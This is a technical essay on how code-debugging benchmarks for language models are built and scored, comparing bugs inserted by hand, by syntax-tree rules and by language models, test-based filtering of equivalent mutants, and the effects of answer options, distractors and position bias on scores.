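Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the 394 bugs came from each method, and nothing in the paper suggests that the annotators aimed for an even split of about 66 each. The easier edits may well be more common, since deleting a bracket takes a second and works in almost any function, while creating an infinite loop requires a function with a suitable loop.

A model's score depends on the mix of bug types as well as on its ability. Suppose a model finds every bug except the infinite loops, where it guesses among four options. If loops make up a sixth of the questions, its expected score is 5/6 + 1/6 × 1/4, or 87.5%. If they make up 5%, it is about 96%.

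Difficulty can also vary widely among bugs that all look obvious to a person. Lee and colleagues tested seven equally likely kinds of syntax error and reported accuracy for each. Averaged over the eleven models they tested in 2024, accuracy was 65% for a missing colon, 61% for a missing parenthesis and 26% for a missing quotation mark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, scored 96% on missing colons and 5% on missing quotation marks. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because a model that found the right line but called the quotation mark "mismatched" instead of "missing" received no credit. These models are long out of date, so the percentages won't carry over to current ones. Still, an average over several kinds of bug can hide a kind that a model almost always misses, and Code.Debug's published scores give only the average.

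*DebugBench* (2024), a collection of short buggy programs, divides its 18 types of bug into four categories: 761 syntax errors, 684 reference errors, 590 logic errors and 2,218 programs with several errors at once. A user can therefore calculate a model's score on each category.

Anyone with the Code.Debug data could recover much of the missing breakdown. They could use the path headings to split each document back into files. Python's parser would then find the syntax and indentation errors, and a linter would find most of the undefined names. A person would have to identify the incorrect argument counts and infinite loops by hand, using the four answer options to narrow the search.

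Python 2 code would complicate the task because Python 3 rejects some of its syntax, such as `print 'Hello'`, which now needs parentheses around the text. PyPI still carries packages from the Python 2 era, and the paper mentions no filter for language version. In such a package, a Python 3 parser would report syntax errors in many functions with no injected bug. A model that applied Python 3's rules strictly might therefore choose a distractor.

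### Why make the bugs obvious?

An obvious bug has an answer that nobody can reasonably dispute. The name `taxes` in `Tax.apply` is wrong whatever the function is for. A subtler edit would be to change the UK rate in `Tax.rate` from 0.20 to 0.25. The annotator knows this is a bug, but the reader can tell only by knowing the British tax rate or finding it elsewhere in the package. If someone changed a 5% discount to 7%, there might be no evidence anywhere. A fair question about a wrong value needs a specification of what the code is supposed to do.

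Benchmarks with subtler bugs usually supply a specification of what the code should do. Each record in *DebugBench* includes the original programming problem and one to three examples of correct input and output. Some versions of the debugging prompt in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) give the model a problem description or a set of tests. A function taken from a PyPI package may have only a one-line comment or none. Writing specifications for functions in 394 packages would have taken much more work than inserting the bugs.

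Obvious bugs also suit annotators who didn't write the packages. An annotator can remove a declaration without understanding the surrounding program, and colleagues can quickly confirm the edit. An obvious error should also stand out from the subtler faults already in the package.

Harder bugs would have revealed little about the models of the time. Those models needed the answer options even to find an unclosed bracket, so all of them would probably have scored near zero on subtle logic errors. Lee and colleagues give a similar reason for their own choice of syntax errors, saying that they wanted to measure simple bugs before moving on to more complex ones and planned to add runtime errors later.

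The drawback is that the six methods cover a narrow range of errors. They include no reversed comparisons, wrong constants, forgotten special cases or pairs of functions that each look right but make different assumptions. *DebugBench* has logic errors in 29% of its single-category programs. *RepoDebug*, which like Code.Debug works with whole repositories, has 22 subtypes of error. The instructions for making bugs in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* specify a "realistic programming error" that changes one line and leaves the rest exactly as it was. A missing bracket would satisfy the one-line rule, but it is a poor example of a realistic error in finished code because the program wouldn't start.

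This narrowness is defensible in a test of long inputs. A model that misses an unclosed bracket in the function it was asked about has plainly failed to use the text, because the bracket is an error whatever the programmer intended. Success is harder to interpret, because a model can find the bracket by counting, without understanding the code.

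## Bugs inserted by programs and by language models

Inserting bugs by hand takes an annotator's time for every question, which keeps hand-made benchmarks small. A program that edits code by fixed rules can make tens of thousands of bugs, and a language model can write mistakes that no rule describes. People can check only a sample of these edits, so designers need another way to make sure each one is a bug.

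### Rules that edit a syntax tree

A program made every bug in *RepoDebug*, a collection of buggy files in eight programming languages. It works on the syntax tree, the structured form of code that a parser produces. A simplified tree for the line `return amount * (1 + percent)` in `Tax.apply` looks like this:

```
return statement
└── multiplication
    ├── name: amount
    └── addition
        ├── number: 1
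        └── name: percent
```

Each node in a syntax tree records where its text starts and ends in the file. A program can therefore find every addition or function call and the exact place to edit it. A plain text search for `+` would also match plus signs in comments and strings.

The paper follows one bug through the process, in a file from the Python project `pgqueuer`:

1. The parser Tree-sitter builds a syntax tree of the file.
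2. A query collects the nodes that suit the chosen error. For a wrong function call, it returns five calls to `NewType`.
3. The program picks the call on line 3 and overwrites its name with `Literal`, which the file also imports. The line `Channel = NewType("Channel", str)` becomes `Channel = Literal("Channel", str)`.
4. The program stores the correct file, the buggy file, the error subtype and the line number.

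Python raises an error as soon as it runs the new line 3, because it doesn't allow calls to `Literal`. The line is outside any function, so this bug wouldn't fit Code.Debug, where every option is the name of a function.

The rules cover 22 subtypes in four groups:

| Group | Subtypes | Share of bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax (9) | `=` for `==`; `==` for `=`; missing closing parenthesis, bracket or brace; missing colon, comma or semicolon; invalid comment or annotation symbol | 53.38% |
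| Reference (5) | Wrong return value, import, class call, function call or parameters | 24.37% |
| Logic (5) | Division by zero; wrong arithmetic operator; missing operand; opposite condition; constant condition | 6.14% |
| Multiple (3) | Two, three or four errors in one file | 16.08% |

In a reference error, the replacement name may be nearly the same as the original (`rows` for `row`), related to it (`fetch_schedule` for `fetch`) or unrelated (`settings` for `register`). The program places reference and logic errors near a change that a developer proposed to the project.

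Logic errors probably make up a low share of the bugs because few places in the code suit them. The program makes at most five bugs of each subtype per file. If every file had enough places for every subtype, logic errors would make up 5/22 of the total, or 23%. Arithmetic close to a proposed change is less common than brackets and commas, which appear throughout code.

The group names are also imprecise. *RepoDebug* counts changing `percent = self.rate(country)` to `percent == self.rate(country)` as a syntax error, but the new line is valid Python, a comparison whose result is unused. The program fails only at run time, when it needs a value for `percent`.

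RepoDebug's developers checked 20 random bugs in each language, 160 in all. Every record was complete, every edit matched its subtype, and 98.85% of the edits had a harmful effect when the code ran. That is a good result for automatically assigned labels. But the test set is less varied than its size suggests, because its 5,438 buggy files come from only 115 originals, about 47 versions of each. The paper also gives conflicting totals for the training set, 34,457 bugs in the text and 43,618 across the languages in a table.

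All 63 source repositories date from after 1 January 2022, a cutoff meant to reduce the chance that models had seen the code in training. But the newest repository dates from October 2024, so a model released in 2026 could have trained on all of them.

Two of the paper's claims are hard to reconcile with the data. The first is that the edited code "remains compilable". Over half of the bugs are syntax errors, such as unclosed brackets, which prevent code from compiling. When the developers ran the whole dataset, only about 5% of the buggy files compiled without failing immediately. This is reassuring about the labels, because nearly every edit visibly broke something, but it also means that few of the bugs are hidden.

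The second claim is that the benchmark tests repository-level debugging. The bugs come from real repositories, and a wrong import can affect several files, but the prompt contains only one buggy file, the list of error types and the instructions. Python prompts in the test set average 3,275 tokens, about a thirty-fifth of the average Code.Debug document. A model can't open another file to check whether an imported class exists there, so it has to judge the import from how the rest of the file uses it.

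### Seven errors in stacked code

Lee and colleagues used a simpler set of rules for *Bug In The Code Stack*. They started with a public collection of about 18,000 short Python samples and used a static checker to remove those with syntax errors. They also removed unusually short or long samples, then stacked randomly chosen ones until the document reached the chosen length.

A program then inserted one of seven syntax errors at the start of the stack, at the end, or 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. Four of the errors remove a colon, parenthesis, quotation mark or comma. Two replace a quotation mark or bracket with the wrong kind. The seventh uses a Python reserved word as a variable name, as in `class = 3`.

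Checking the samples first gives this design an advantage over Code.Debug, because the inserted error should be the only syntax error in the document.

Removing a comma doesn't always make the code invalid. If the program removes the comma from `["red", "blue"]`, Python joins the two strings into `"redblue"` and reports no syntax error. Removing the last comma from `[1, 2,]` doesn't change the list. Lee and colleagues describe checking the samples before the edit but not after it. Running Python's parser on the finished document would catch both cases.

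### Asking GPT-4 for a bug

*DebugBench* used GPT-4 to insert bugs into correct C++, Java and Python solutions to problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The solutions averaged 468 tokens. GPT-4 received a solution and one of 15 error types, with instructions to add a bug of that type, explain it in 15 words and leave no comments about it in the code. A simple script then combined single bugs to make versions with two, three or four bugs.

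This approach doesn't need a separate rule for editing each kind of code. A designer can ask for a "condition error" and let the model choose a suitable condition and a way to break it. It was also cheap, as the developers estimated the cost of 2,760 requests at $124.20, or 4.5 cents each at the prices of the time.

GPT-4 didn't always follow the prompt, so the developers kept a program only if it failed at least one of LeetCode's tests, had no comment revealing the bug, and came with an explanation that matched the error type. Of 3,000 programs, 79.2% met these conditions. Three programmers then inspected 180 cases and judged that 92.1% met all their criteria, including resemblance to bugs in actual debugging. In one rejected case, GPT-4 was supposed to call an undefined method but introduced infinite recursion instead. In another, it named an undefined object `undefined`.

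Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) found in *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* that Python could not parse 832 of DebugBench's 1,414 Python programs, or 59%. They took this as evidence that language models tend to insert shallow bugs. But DebugBench's design explains part of the figure. Syntax errors are one of its bug categories, and just over half of its programs contain several bugs, so a single syntax error among them stops the parser. Whatever the cause, a parser can detect that most of the Python programs contain a bug without analyzing what they do.

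Some programs also contained text that revealed the bug. One had a variable called `unclosedString` whose text began "bug introduction". Another contained the comment "Here is the bug", despite the prompt and the filter. A third had a stray `bug` tag in the middle of an expression, probably because the prompt told GPT-4 to put such tags around its code. A model can find these bugs by looking for the word "bug", so a correct answer is not evidence that it read the program.

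Language models asked to insert bugs tend to add comments pointing them out unless the prompt tells them not to. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) noticed this in *SWE-smith*, a system that produces training tasks for coding models, and prohibited such comments in its prompt.

Rules can also leave signs that a bug was inserted. RepoDebug's division rule puts an expression in parentheses and adds `/0`, which a programmer is very unlikely to write by accident. A search for `/0` would find many of these bugs. The missing-operand rule can produce much subtler bugs. In `pgqueuer`, it reduced a calculation of elapsed time to `timespan = epsilon`, which looks ordinary but gives the wrong value.

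### Writing the bug as a diff

Szalontai and colleagues built a benchmark, MegaBugFix, to avoid the faults they had found. They first asked ordinary language models for buggy programs, but the bugs were often too simple. Training a model to write a complete buggy program didn't help much either, because it often returned the original program unchanged.

They then trained a model to write only a diff, a list of the lines to remove and add. A diff that breaks `Tax.apply` could look like this:

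```diff
 def apply(self, amount, country):
     percent = self.rate(country)
-    return amount * (1 + percent)
+    return amount * (1 - percent)
```

A model that writes its change as a diff is less likely to copy out the whole program unchanged. The diff also records which lines changed, which a benchmark needs for its answer key.

The training examples came from Project CodeNet, a collection of almost 14 million answers to programming problems. Szalontai and colleagues looked for pairs in which the same person had submitted a correct program and a similar one that produced wrong output. They standardized the layout so that spacing wouldn't appear as a change, and filtered the pairs down to 10,310. They then trained WizardCoder-13B-Python, an open model, to take the correct program and write a diff that changes it into the wrong one.

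One of the filters was meant to remove harmless rearrangements, such as `a + b` to `b + a`. It sorted the characters in the removed lines and in the added lines, and rejected the pair if the results were at least 80% alike. Those two expressions are identical once sorted. But the filter would also reject a pair whose only change was from `a - b` to `b - a`, which is usually a real bug, or from `while i < len(items):` to `while i <= len(items):`. Some of the smallest human mistakes were therefore missing from the training examples.

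The trained model made ten attempts to break each of 3,438 correct programs from six public collections. Szalontai and colleagues discarded attempts that Python couldn't parse, that repeated another attempt, that left the program unchanged, or that changed too much of it. They also discarded any altered program that still passed all its tests. This left 12,629 buggy programs, or 37% of the roughly 34,000 attempts.

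When the tests ran, the most common failure was a wrong output without a crash. Code.Debug's six methods don't include this kind of bug. However, the programs are tiny, with a median length of 10 lines and three changed lines. In MegaBugFix, a model has to repair the program, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well it searches a long document or chooses between named functions.

Szalontai and colleagues tested 13 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The models consistently scored lower on MegaBugFix than on HumanEvalFix, QuixBugs and the Python part of MdEval, three established repair benchmarks. The gap was especially large for CodeGemma-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. The researchers attribute the gap to MegaBugFix's more complex bugs and more varied programs. Lower scores alone can't establish that, because a program is also hard to repair when its purpose is unclear.

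A second experiment gives firmer evidence that the bugs are useful. Four models trained on MegaBugFix became better at repairing the programs in HumanEvalFix and MdEval. The researchers had removed all training programs that came from HumanEval, the source of HumanEvalFix. The result shows that training on these bugs also helps models repair other short programs, though all four models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

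### How to prove that an edit is a bug

An edit can look like a bug and change nothing. Programmers call this an equivalent mutant. The term comes from mutation testing, in which they make small changes to a program, called mutants, to find out whether its tests fail. Changing `1 + percent` to `percent + 1` is an easy case. A less obvious one is the loop in the working version of `Cart.find`:

```python
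# before
while i < len(self.items):

# after
while i != len(self.items):
```

Both loops stop at the same point, even though the new condition looks suspicious, because `i` starts at zero and rises by one each time, so it always reaches the length exactly. If a benchmark counted this edit as a bug, the question would have no right answer, but the scoring program would still mark one option correct.

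No program can recognize every equivalent mutant, for much the same reason that none can recognize every endless loop. Designers instead run the package's test suite on the original code, apply the edit and run the suite again. If a test that passed before now fails, the edit has changed something that a developer thought worth testing.

Suppose the shop package has a single test, which checks that British tax turns 100 into 120. Three possible edits would give these results:

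| Edit | Test result | Is it a bug? |
|---|---|---|
| `1 + percent` to `1 - percent` | Fails, since the answer is now 80 | Yes |
| `1 + percent` to `percent + 1` | Passes | No, it is an equivalent mutant |
| Tax rate outside the UK from 0.10 to 0.15 | Passes | Yes, but no test covers it |

A designer who keeps only the edits that make the test fail would correctly drop the equivalent mutant, but would also drop the wrong tax rate. The method therefore produces few false bugs but loses some real ones. It works badly when test results vary between runs, which is why Szalontai and colleagues fixed all random seeds.

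Yang and colleagues measured how many edits such a filter removes. They prepared 128 Python repositories with working test suites, broke them in several ways, and kept an edit only if it made at least one passing test fail. The results for four of their methods were:

| Method | Edits that broke a test | Model cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Rules applied to a syntax tree | 40.2% | None |
| Model asked to add a bug to a function | 56.0% | 0.38 cents |
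| Model asked to write a function again from its description | 35.0% | 3.93 cents |
| Model asked to undo a past change to the project | 33.8% | 5.53 cents |

Nearly 60% of the rule-based edits broke no test. Some were harmless and others were in code that the tests didn't cover, but the figures don't show how many there were of each. Any benchmark that inserts logic errors by rule without running tests may therefore include edits that aren't bugs. The risk is smaller for a set made mostly of syntax errors, because a parser can confirm those.

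Including failed attempts, a usable bug cost about 0.7 cents when a model added it directly and 16 cents when a model undid an old change. Preparing the repositories took one researcher about 20 hours, and attempts to prepare 17 others failed. Yang and colleagues also discarded any edit that made the tests run for more than two minutes. That limit would remove the version of `Cart.find` with an infinite loop if a test reached the loop, so their method tends to exclude infinite loops, one of Code.Debug's six kinds of bug.

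### Bugs made by accident

*BugPilot* applies the same requirement but has an agent make the changes. An agent is a language model that can open and edit files and run commands over many steps. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to the repositories that Yang and colleagues had prepared, and compared two ways of obtaining bugs.

In BugInstruct, the agent broke the code on purpose. In FeatAdd, it tried to add a new feature without disturbing the existing ones. If a test failed afterwards, the researchers kept the result as a bug; otherwise, the agent continued to change the code.

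The accidental bugs were larger and harder to repair than the deliberate ones. FeatAdd changed an average of 4.2 files and added a net 416 lines, while BugInstruct changed an average of 1.3 files. Claude Sonnet 4 later repaired 41.4% of the FeatAdd bugs, compared with 54.6% of those from BugInstruct and 65.9% of those from SWE-smith.

FeatAdd's bugs are poorly suited to a question like Code.Debug's, which asks for one broken function and so needs a bug with a single location. They are not limited to one location because the method is meant to imitate ordinary development. When a new feature changes several files and an old test fails, the cause may be the way two functions work together.

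A newer method aims to produce realistic bugs with smaller changes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, collected 13,407 real bug fixes from 688 repositories and reversed them to get examples of how to break working code. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on these examples. In one version, the trained model describes a change in words and a second model makes it as an ordinary edit. The second model isn't told that the aim is to create a bug, which should also make it less likely to add comments that give the bug away.

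Each method had up to five attempts to break a test in each target file, and Chen and colleagues rejected trivial changes such as replacing a function's code with `pass`. The two-model version succeeded for 94% of the targets. The simpler version, in which the trained model writes the diff itself, succeeded for 72.6% and used about 17,000 tokens per bug, compared with 2.29 million for FeatAdd.

### Hand, rule and model compared

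| | By hand | By rule | By language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | An annotator's time for every bug | Almost nothing per edit once the rules exist | From under a cent to several cents for simple edits; much more for agents |
| Realism | Depends on the instructions; Code.Debug asks for obvious errors | Limited to the listed patterns, some of them artificial | Varies widely, and improves with training on human mistakes |
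| Subtlety | Can be high, if the annotator understands the package | Mostly low for syntax errors; higher for changed operators and conditions | Can be high, but untrained models often choose simple bugs or leave traces |
| Certainty of the label | Good for obvious errors that a colleague has reviewed | Exact place and subtype, but no guarantee of any effect | The diff gives the place; the error type may be wrong and the edit harmless |

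Tests can make the last row much stronger for all three methods, but then the designer can only use packages with a good test suite. That restriction is hardly worthwhile for syntax errors, but it is for logic errors, because a person reading the edit may not see that it is harmless.

How a bug is inserted also affects how much code a model has to read. *SWE-Hub* (2026), which describes a system for producing programming tasks, notes that edits inside one function tend to cause failures close to the edit. Adding more bugs of this kind, even subtle ones, wouldn't necessarily require a model to connect distant parts of a package.

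SWE-smith's edits could still be used to build a stricter version of Code.Debug. Apart from combined bugs and undone changes, each edit affects one function or class, so the edits to functions already have the single location that a multiple-choice question needs. A designer could choose function edits that break a test and join the package, including its test files, into one document. The failing test would then supply the missing specification. A model that read a British rate of 0.25 in `Tax.rate` could find a test, perhaps 50,000 tokens away, that expects 120 from 100, and work out which function is wrong.

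## What the four answer options change

Zhang and colleagues added the four answer options to Code.Debug after their first trials, in which no model could find even an unclosed bracket in a full package. They wrote that the options were meant to make the task manageable and that they looked forward to models that could solve it without them.

### From hundreds of functions to four

The paper doesn't report how many functions the packages contain. Suppose an average package has 600, which would allow about 190 tokens for each. The options then change the task like this:

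| | No options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that could be the answer | 600 | 4 |
| Chance of a lucky guess | 0.17% | 25% |
| Lucky guesses expected in 394 questions | Fewer than 1 | 98 to 99 |
| Code in those functions | About 114,700 tokens | About 760 tokens |

The answer options also make false alarms less likely to affect a model's score. Suppose a reader always notices the injected bug but also wrongly suspects 1% of correct functions. In the full package, that reader would wrongly suspect about six functions. With only three distractors, there is a 97% chance that the reader would wrongly suspect none of them. A model could therefore score well on Code.Debug and still raise too many false alarms to be a good bug finder, because the functions it would wrongly flag rarely appear among the options.

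The reader also knows that exactly one of the four functions is broken. In the shop example, someone might be unsure whether `percent` in `Tax.apply` gets its value from another file. They would have to find out if there were no options, but with the options they can choose `Tax.apply` because the other three functions look fine.

However, the four options can help only after the model has read the whole package. The prompt mentions them at the start but doesn't name the functions until after the code. Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so what they store about each line can't depend on names that appear later. The prompt then instructs the model to look up the four functions and repeat their content before answering.

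### Looking up the four names

A program can do that look-up with much less computation. Zhang and colleagues admit that the options make many questions "easily solved by external retrieval preprocess", meaning a search that picks out the relevant code before the model reads anything. They ask users not to do this, to keep the comparison fair.

An agent with a text search and a parser would need only a few steps. It would split the document into files at the path headings, then run something like this on each file:

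```python
import ast

def find(source, class_name, function_name):
    for node in ast.parse(source).body:
        if isinstance(node, ast.ClassDef) and node.name == class_name:
            for item in node.body:
                if isinstance(item, ast.FunctionDef) and item.name == function_name:
                    return ast.get_source_segment(source, item)
```

The code looks for a class with the right name, then for the function inside it, and returns the function's text. For the shop question, with the indentation tidied, the agent would have this to judge:

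```python
# A. Cart.total
def total(self):
    return sum(price for name, price in self.items)

# B. Receipt.line
def line(self, name, price):
    return f"{name}: {price:.2f}"

# C. Tax.apply
def apply(self, amount, country):
    return amount * (1 + percent)

# D. Tax.rate
def rate(self, country):
    return 0.20 if country == "UK" else 0.10
```

If the injected bug is a syntax or indentation error, the parser will reject the file that contains it. The agent can search the text for `class Tax` and `def apply` instead, but it may not need to. If only one file fails to parse and it contains only one of the four functions, the parse failure is enough to identify the answer.

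Some bugs need one more look-up, such as the definition of a called function or the top of the file. That adds perhaps a few hundred tokens, so the agent still reads around 1% of the package.

Ordinary coding agents already have the tools to check each option. In *Breakpoint* (2025), a benchmark of code repair, agents can search all Python files for a piece of text and read a named function or class from a file. Checking all four options with one search and one read each would take eight calls. *Breakpoint* also has a targeted mode, where the agent knows which function to repair, and a discovery mode, where it doesn't. Code.Debug's options put a model between these two modes, but much closer to the targeted one.

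Upasani and colleagues came close to testing retrieval on Code.Debug when they shortened its prompts. They ran a small model on the whole prompt, including the option names, and measured its attention to each token as it began to answer. They kept the 128-token chunks that received the most attention and passed only those to a larger model.

| Larger model | Text kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | All | 67.5% |
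| | 20% | 64.7% |
| | 15% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | All | 74.4% |
| | 30% | 70.3% |
| | 25% | 68.0% |
| | 15% | 62.4% |

A perfect reader who received a random 15% of the functions would score about 40%, even after ruling out every bug-free option it could see. DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.4%, so the small model must have selected relevant code far more often than chance. It was much less precise than a search for the function names, which would return all four functions in under 1% of the text. Cutting the document into fixed chunks may explain part of the loss, since a chunk can end in the middle of a function.

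This selection step is a form of the retrieval that Zhang and colleagues wanted to exclude. It is reasonable in a study of prompt compression, which aims to keep the relevant text, but the resulting scores shouldn't be ranked with those of models given the full input.

Other systems let the model do the searching. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) stores a long input as a variable in a programming environment, and the model examines it by writing code. The paper reports that this approach can handle inputs beyond the model's context window, as coding agents such as Claude Code can, and that it beats other general-purpose methods on most long-input tests. The model can also call itself on pieces of the text, which seems unnecessary for finding four named functions and may make results worse. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction, found that models with one level of such calls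 did worse than plain models on simple retrieval.

An agent's score on Code.Debug would mostly reflect how well it judges four short functions. If the package were ten times longer, the agent would read hardly any more of it.

### Random and plausible wrong answers

The choice of distractors can make a four-option question nearly trivial or very hard. For InfiniteBench's multiple-choice questions about novels, Zhang and colleagues told annotators to make the options challenging. For Code.Debug, they say only that the three distractors are free of bugs.

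DebugEval is a benchmark of short programs in Python, C++ and Java. For its localization task, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *COAST*, took single-bug programs from DebugBench and compared each with its correct version. The line that differed became the right answer. They drew three other lines from the same program at random as distractors, then checked the questions by hand to remove weak or duplicate options.

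This method works only if the bug occupies a line that a model can point to, so Yang, Wang and colleagues left out every bug whose repair inserts or deletes a line. In the shop package, that rule would exclude the bug in `Tax.apply`, whose repair puts back a missing line, and the endless loop in `Cart.find`, which lacks the line `i += 1`. Missing code is a common kind of mistake, and Code.Debug can include it because a function can be the right answer even when the bug is a missing line.

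*MDEVAL* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2024), which covers 20 programming languages, offers four snippets instead of four lines. All four come from the buggy program, but the paper gives no rule for choosing the incorrect ones. The programs average about 320 tokens.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, chose the right line in 84.8% of DebugEval's Python questions but the right snippet in only 44.3% of MdEval's. Both tests use short programs and offer four options, so blind guessing would score 25% on either. The distractors may explain only part of the 40-point gap, since the bugs also differ. GPT-4 wrote DebugBench's bugs, and human annotators wrote MdEval's.

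Distractors chosen at random are often easy to rule out. A package contains many functions like `Receipt.header`, whose only line returns a shop's name in capitals. If two of the three distractors are that simple, a model can rule them out and guess between the remaining two options, with a 50% chance of being right without finding the bug.

A plausible distractor is correct but looks wrong. Suppose `shop/tax.py` begins with the line `DEFAULT_RATE = 0.10`, and the class `Tax` has one more function:

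```python
def fallback(self, amount):
    return amount * (1 + DEFAULT_RATE)

def apply(self, amount, country):
    return amount * (1 + percent)
```

Both functions use a name they don't define. Only the rest of the file shows that `DEFAULT_RATE` has a value and `percent` doesn't. With `Tax.fallback` as an option, an agent that read only the four functions would have to guess between two of them. A designer could find such distractors automatically by searching for functions that depend on something defined elsewhere.

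A recent experiment suggests that how distractors look matters more than how many there are. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted one-line faults in short Python programs and asked three models to name the faulty line. They then rewrote the programs in several ways without changing their behaviour. One rewrite made the typical program five times as long by adding dead code, warning comments and conditions that were always true, but it had almost no effect on accuracy.

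Other rewrites restructured the loops and wrapped conditions in double negatives, such as `not (not (price > 0))`, which were odd but correct. On the programs with these rewrites, two models, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8, made 157 errors on faults they had always found in the original versions. In 110 of these errors, they blamed a doubly negated condition, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines.

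Three strange-looking but correct functions would therefore probably make a harder Code.Debug question than thirty ordinary ones. They would also make the question a fairer test of reading code, since a model would have to work out that the strange code is correct.

### Letters, order and clues in the names

A model can also favour an answer for reasons unrelated to the code. In another DebugEval task, models choose the type of error from four options: A for syntax, B for reference, C for logic and D for multiple errors. Yang, Wang and colleagues used the same number of programs of each type, so an unbiased model should choose each letter about a quarter of the time.

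DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small open model, answered "logic" almost every time, so its 99.5% accuracy on Python programs with logic errors is misleading on its own. It scored only 3.2% on those with syntax errors, 3.2% on those with reference errors and 0.5% on those with multiple errors. Its accuracy over all three languages was 26.2%.

Training can move such a habit without removing it:

| Model | A. Syntax | B. Reference | C. Logic | D. Multiple |
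|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 0.8% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| The same model after debugging training | 11.4% | 3.9% | 8.6% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a much larger model | 28.0% | 7.2% | 36.8% | 28.0% |

Yang, Wang and colleagues describe the trained model's answers as more evenly spread. The model started choosing A, but its most frequent answer made up a larger share of the total than before training, and its accuracy on the task fell from 36.6% to 33.8%.

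These figures can't separate a bias toward the letter C from a bias toward the words "logic error", because each letter kept the same meaning throughout. Reordering the options would separate the two. DebugEval reorders them in its two-way task, where a model is given a correct and a buggy version of a program and must identify the buggy one. The model answers twice, with the versions in opposite orders, and gets credit only if it is right both times. A model that always chooses the first version scores zero, and one that guesses at random each time scores 25% on average.

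Some models did very badly under this rule. Llama 2 7B scored 1.6%, compared with 92.0% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Random guessing would have scored far higher than 1.6%, so Llama 2 7B must nearly always have chosen the same position or failed to give a usable answer. MdEval has a similar two-way test but shows the versions only once, in random order. Small open models scored around 50% on it, which could mean blind guessing, a fixed preference for one position, or real skill on a few programs combined with systematic errors on the rest.

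A designer could apply the same idea to Code.Debug by asking each question four times and moving every option one place each time, so the right answer appears once under each letter. A model that always chose A would then score exactly 25%. If credit required being right all four times, that model would score zero, and a model that guessed at random would earn credit on one question in 256 on average.

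In Code.Debug, the options follow the code, so everything before them is identical in all four versions. A system that keeps its KV cache can process the package once and reuse the result, which leaves writing the four answers as most of the extra computation. Without that reuse, four passes through the benchmark would come to about 180 million tokens.

The function names may also contain clues. An annotator needs a function with a loop to create an endless loop, and a function with a variable to delete a declaration. The broken functions are therefore likely to be longer than average, while random distractors include many short ones. A model that knows Python could guess from the names that `Parser.read_block` has more room for a bug than `Token.__repr__`.

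A tester could measure this effect by removing the package from the prompt and asking the model to choose from the four names alone. Each question would take only a few dozen tokens. If the names contain no clues, models should score about 25%. With 394 questions, a score in the mid-thirties would be hard to explain by luck. Memorized answers could also produce such a score, but repeating the test on new packages would rule that out.

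### Choosing, naming, classifying and repairing

A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, although people often call them all debugging. Choosing `Tax.apply` from a list requires less than naming the faulty line without help. Naming the type of error requires the model to use the error categories as the benchmark defines them. Repair requires working code, which the model may be able to write without identifying the fault.

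The MdEval results show how far apart the scores can be. Liu and colleagues gave the same models all three of its main tasks, each with 1,299 questions:

| Model | Repairs the program | Chooses the faulty snippet from 4 | Names the error type from 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 72.9% | 68.1% | 32.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 70.3% | 64.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 56.1% | 24.2% |
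| GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 36.8% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.7% | 26.8% | 8.4% |
| Blind guessing | Close to 0% | 25% | 2% |

The five models, all of them old, have repair scores within 12 points of one another, but their scores for choosing a snippet differ by up to 41 points. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B repaired most of the programs but did barely better than random guessing when asked where the bug was.

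Liu and colleagues suggest that language models handle information about location poorly, but there are other possible reasons. In the repair task, the models received a description of what the program should do, while the localization task, as the paper defines it, supplies only the buggy code. Without a specification, a bug such as a wrong tax rate is hard to spot. Some small models also failed to answer the multiple-choice task in the required format, which lowered their scores. A model that knows a standard solution to the problem can also repair the program by writing that solution out, without looking for the mistake.

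Models used to find it very hard to name the faulty line without answer options, but this is no longer true for short programs. The three models tested by Daxerer and colleagues named the faulty line in 98.2% to 99.9% of the original programs without running the code. The faults were subtler than most of those in Code.Debug. They included numbers off by one, wrong operators and wrong variables, and the code still ran. However, the models had a description of each problem, and the typical program had only about 13 lines, so a blind guess would have been right roughly 8% of the time.

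Daxerer and colleagues' results make it worth running Code.Debug again without the answer options, though results from a 13-line program are poor evidence about a package with thousands of lines. The answers would be easy to score, since a script can check a function name as easily as a letter.

Line numbers are harder to score. Some of Daxerer and colleagues' rewrites split the faulty statement over several lines, so they accepted any line of that statement as correct. When they scored the same answers but accepted only the exact line with the changed expression, Luna 6's accuracy on rewritten programs fell from 96.7% to 89.4%. If the bug is a missing line, the scorer also has to decide which existing line should count as correct.

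Real projects are much harder than short programs. In *SWE Context Bench* (2026), coding agents had to find the right place to edit on their own. Three of the agents, running on Qwen3.5-plus, GLM-5 and MiniMax 2.7, found the right file in 52% to 54% of cases, the right function in about 17% and the right line in 12% to 13%. The drop from file to function suggests that Code.Debug makes the task much easier by naming four functions, though the tasks differ in too many other ways to compare the scores directly.

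Two of those agents also resolved tasks more often than they got the function right. GLM-5's agent resolved 18.4% of the tasks but got the function right in 16.9%, and MiniMax's resolved 19.7% but got it right in 17.1%. Some of their successful changes must have been in places that the benchmark counted as wrong. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a bug can often be fixed in more than one place. If a function call doesn't match the function's definition, for example, a programmer can change either one.

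### Repairs that rewrite working code

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* tests whether a model that scores well on repair, which looks like the most demanding of these tasks, has found the bug. It measures which lines the model changes as well as whether the program works afterwards.

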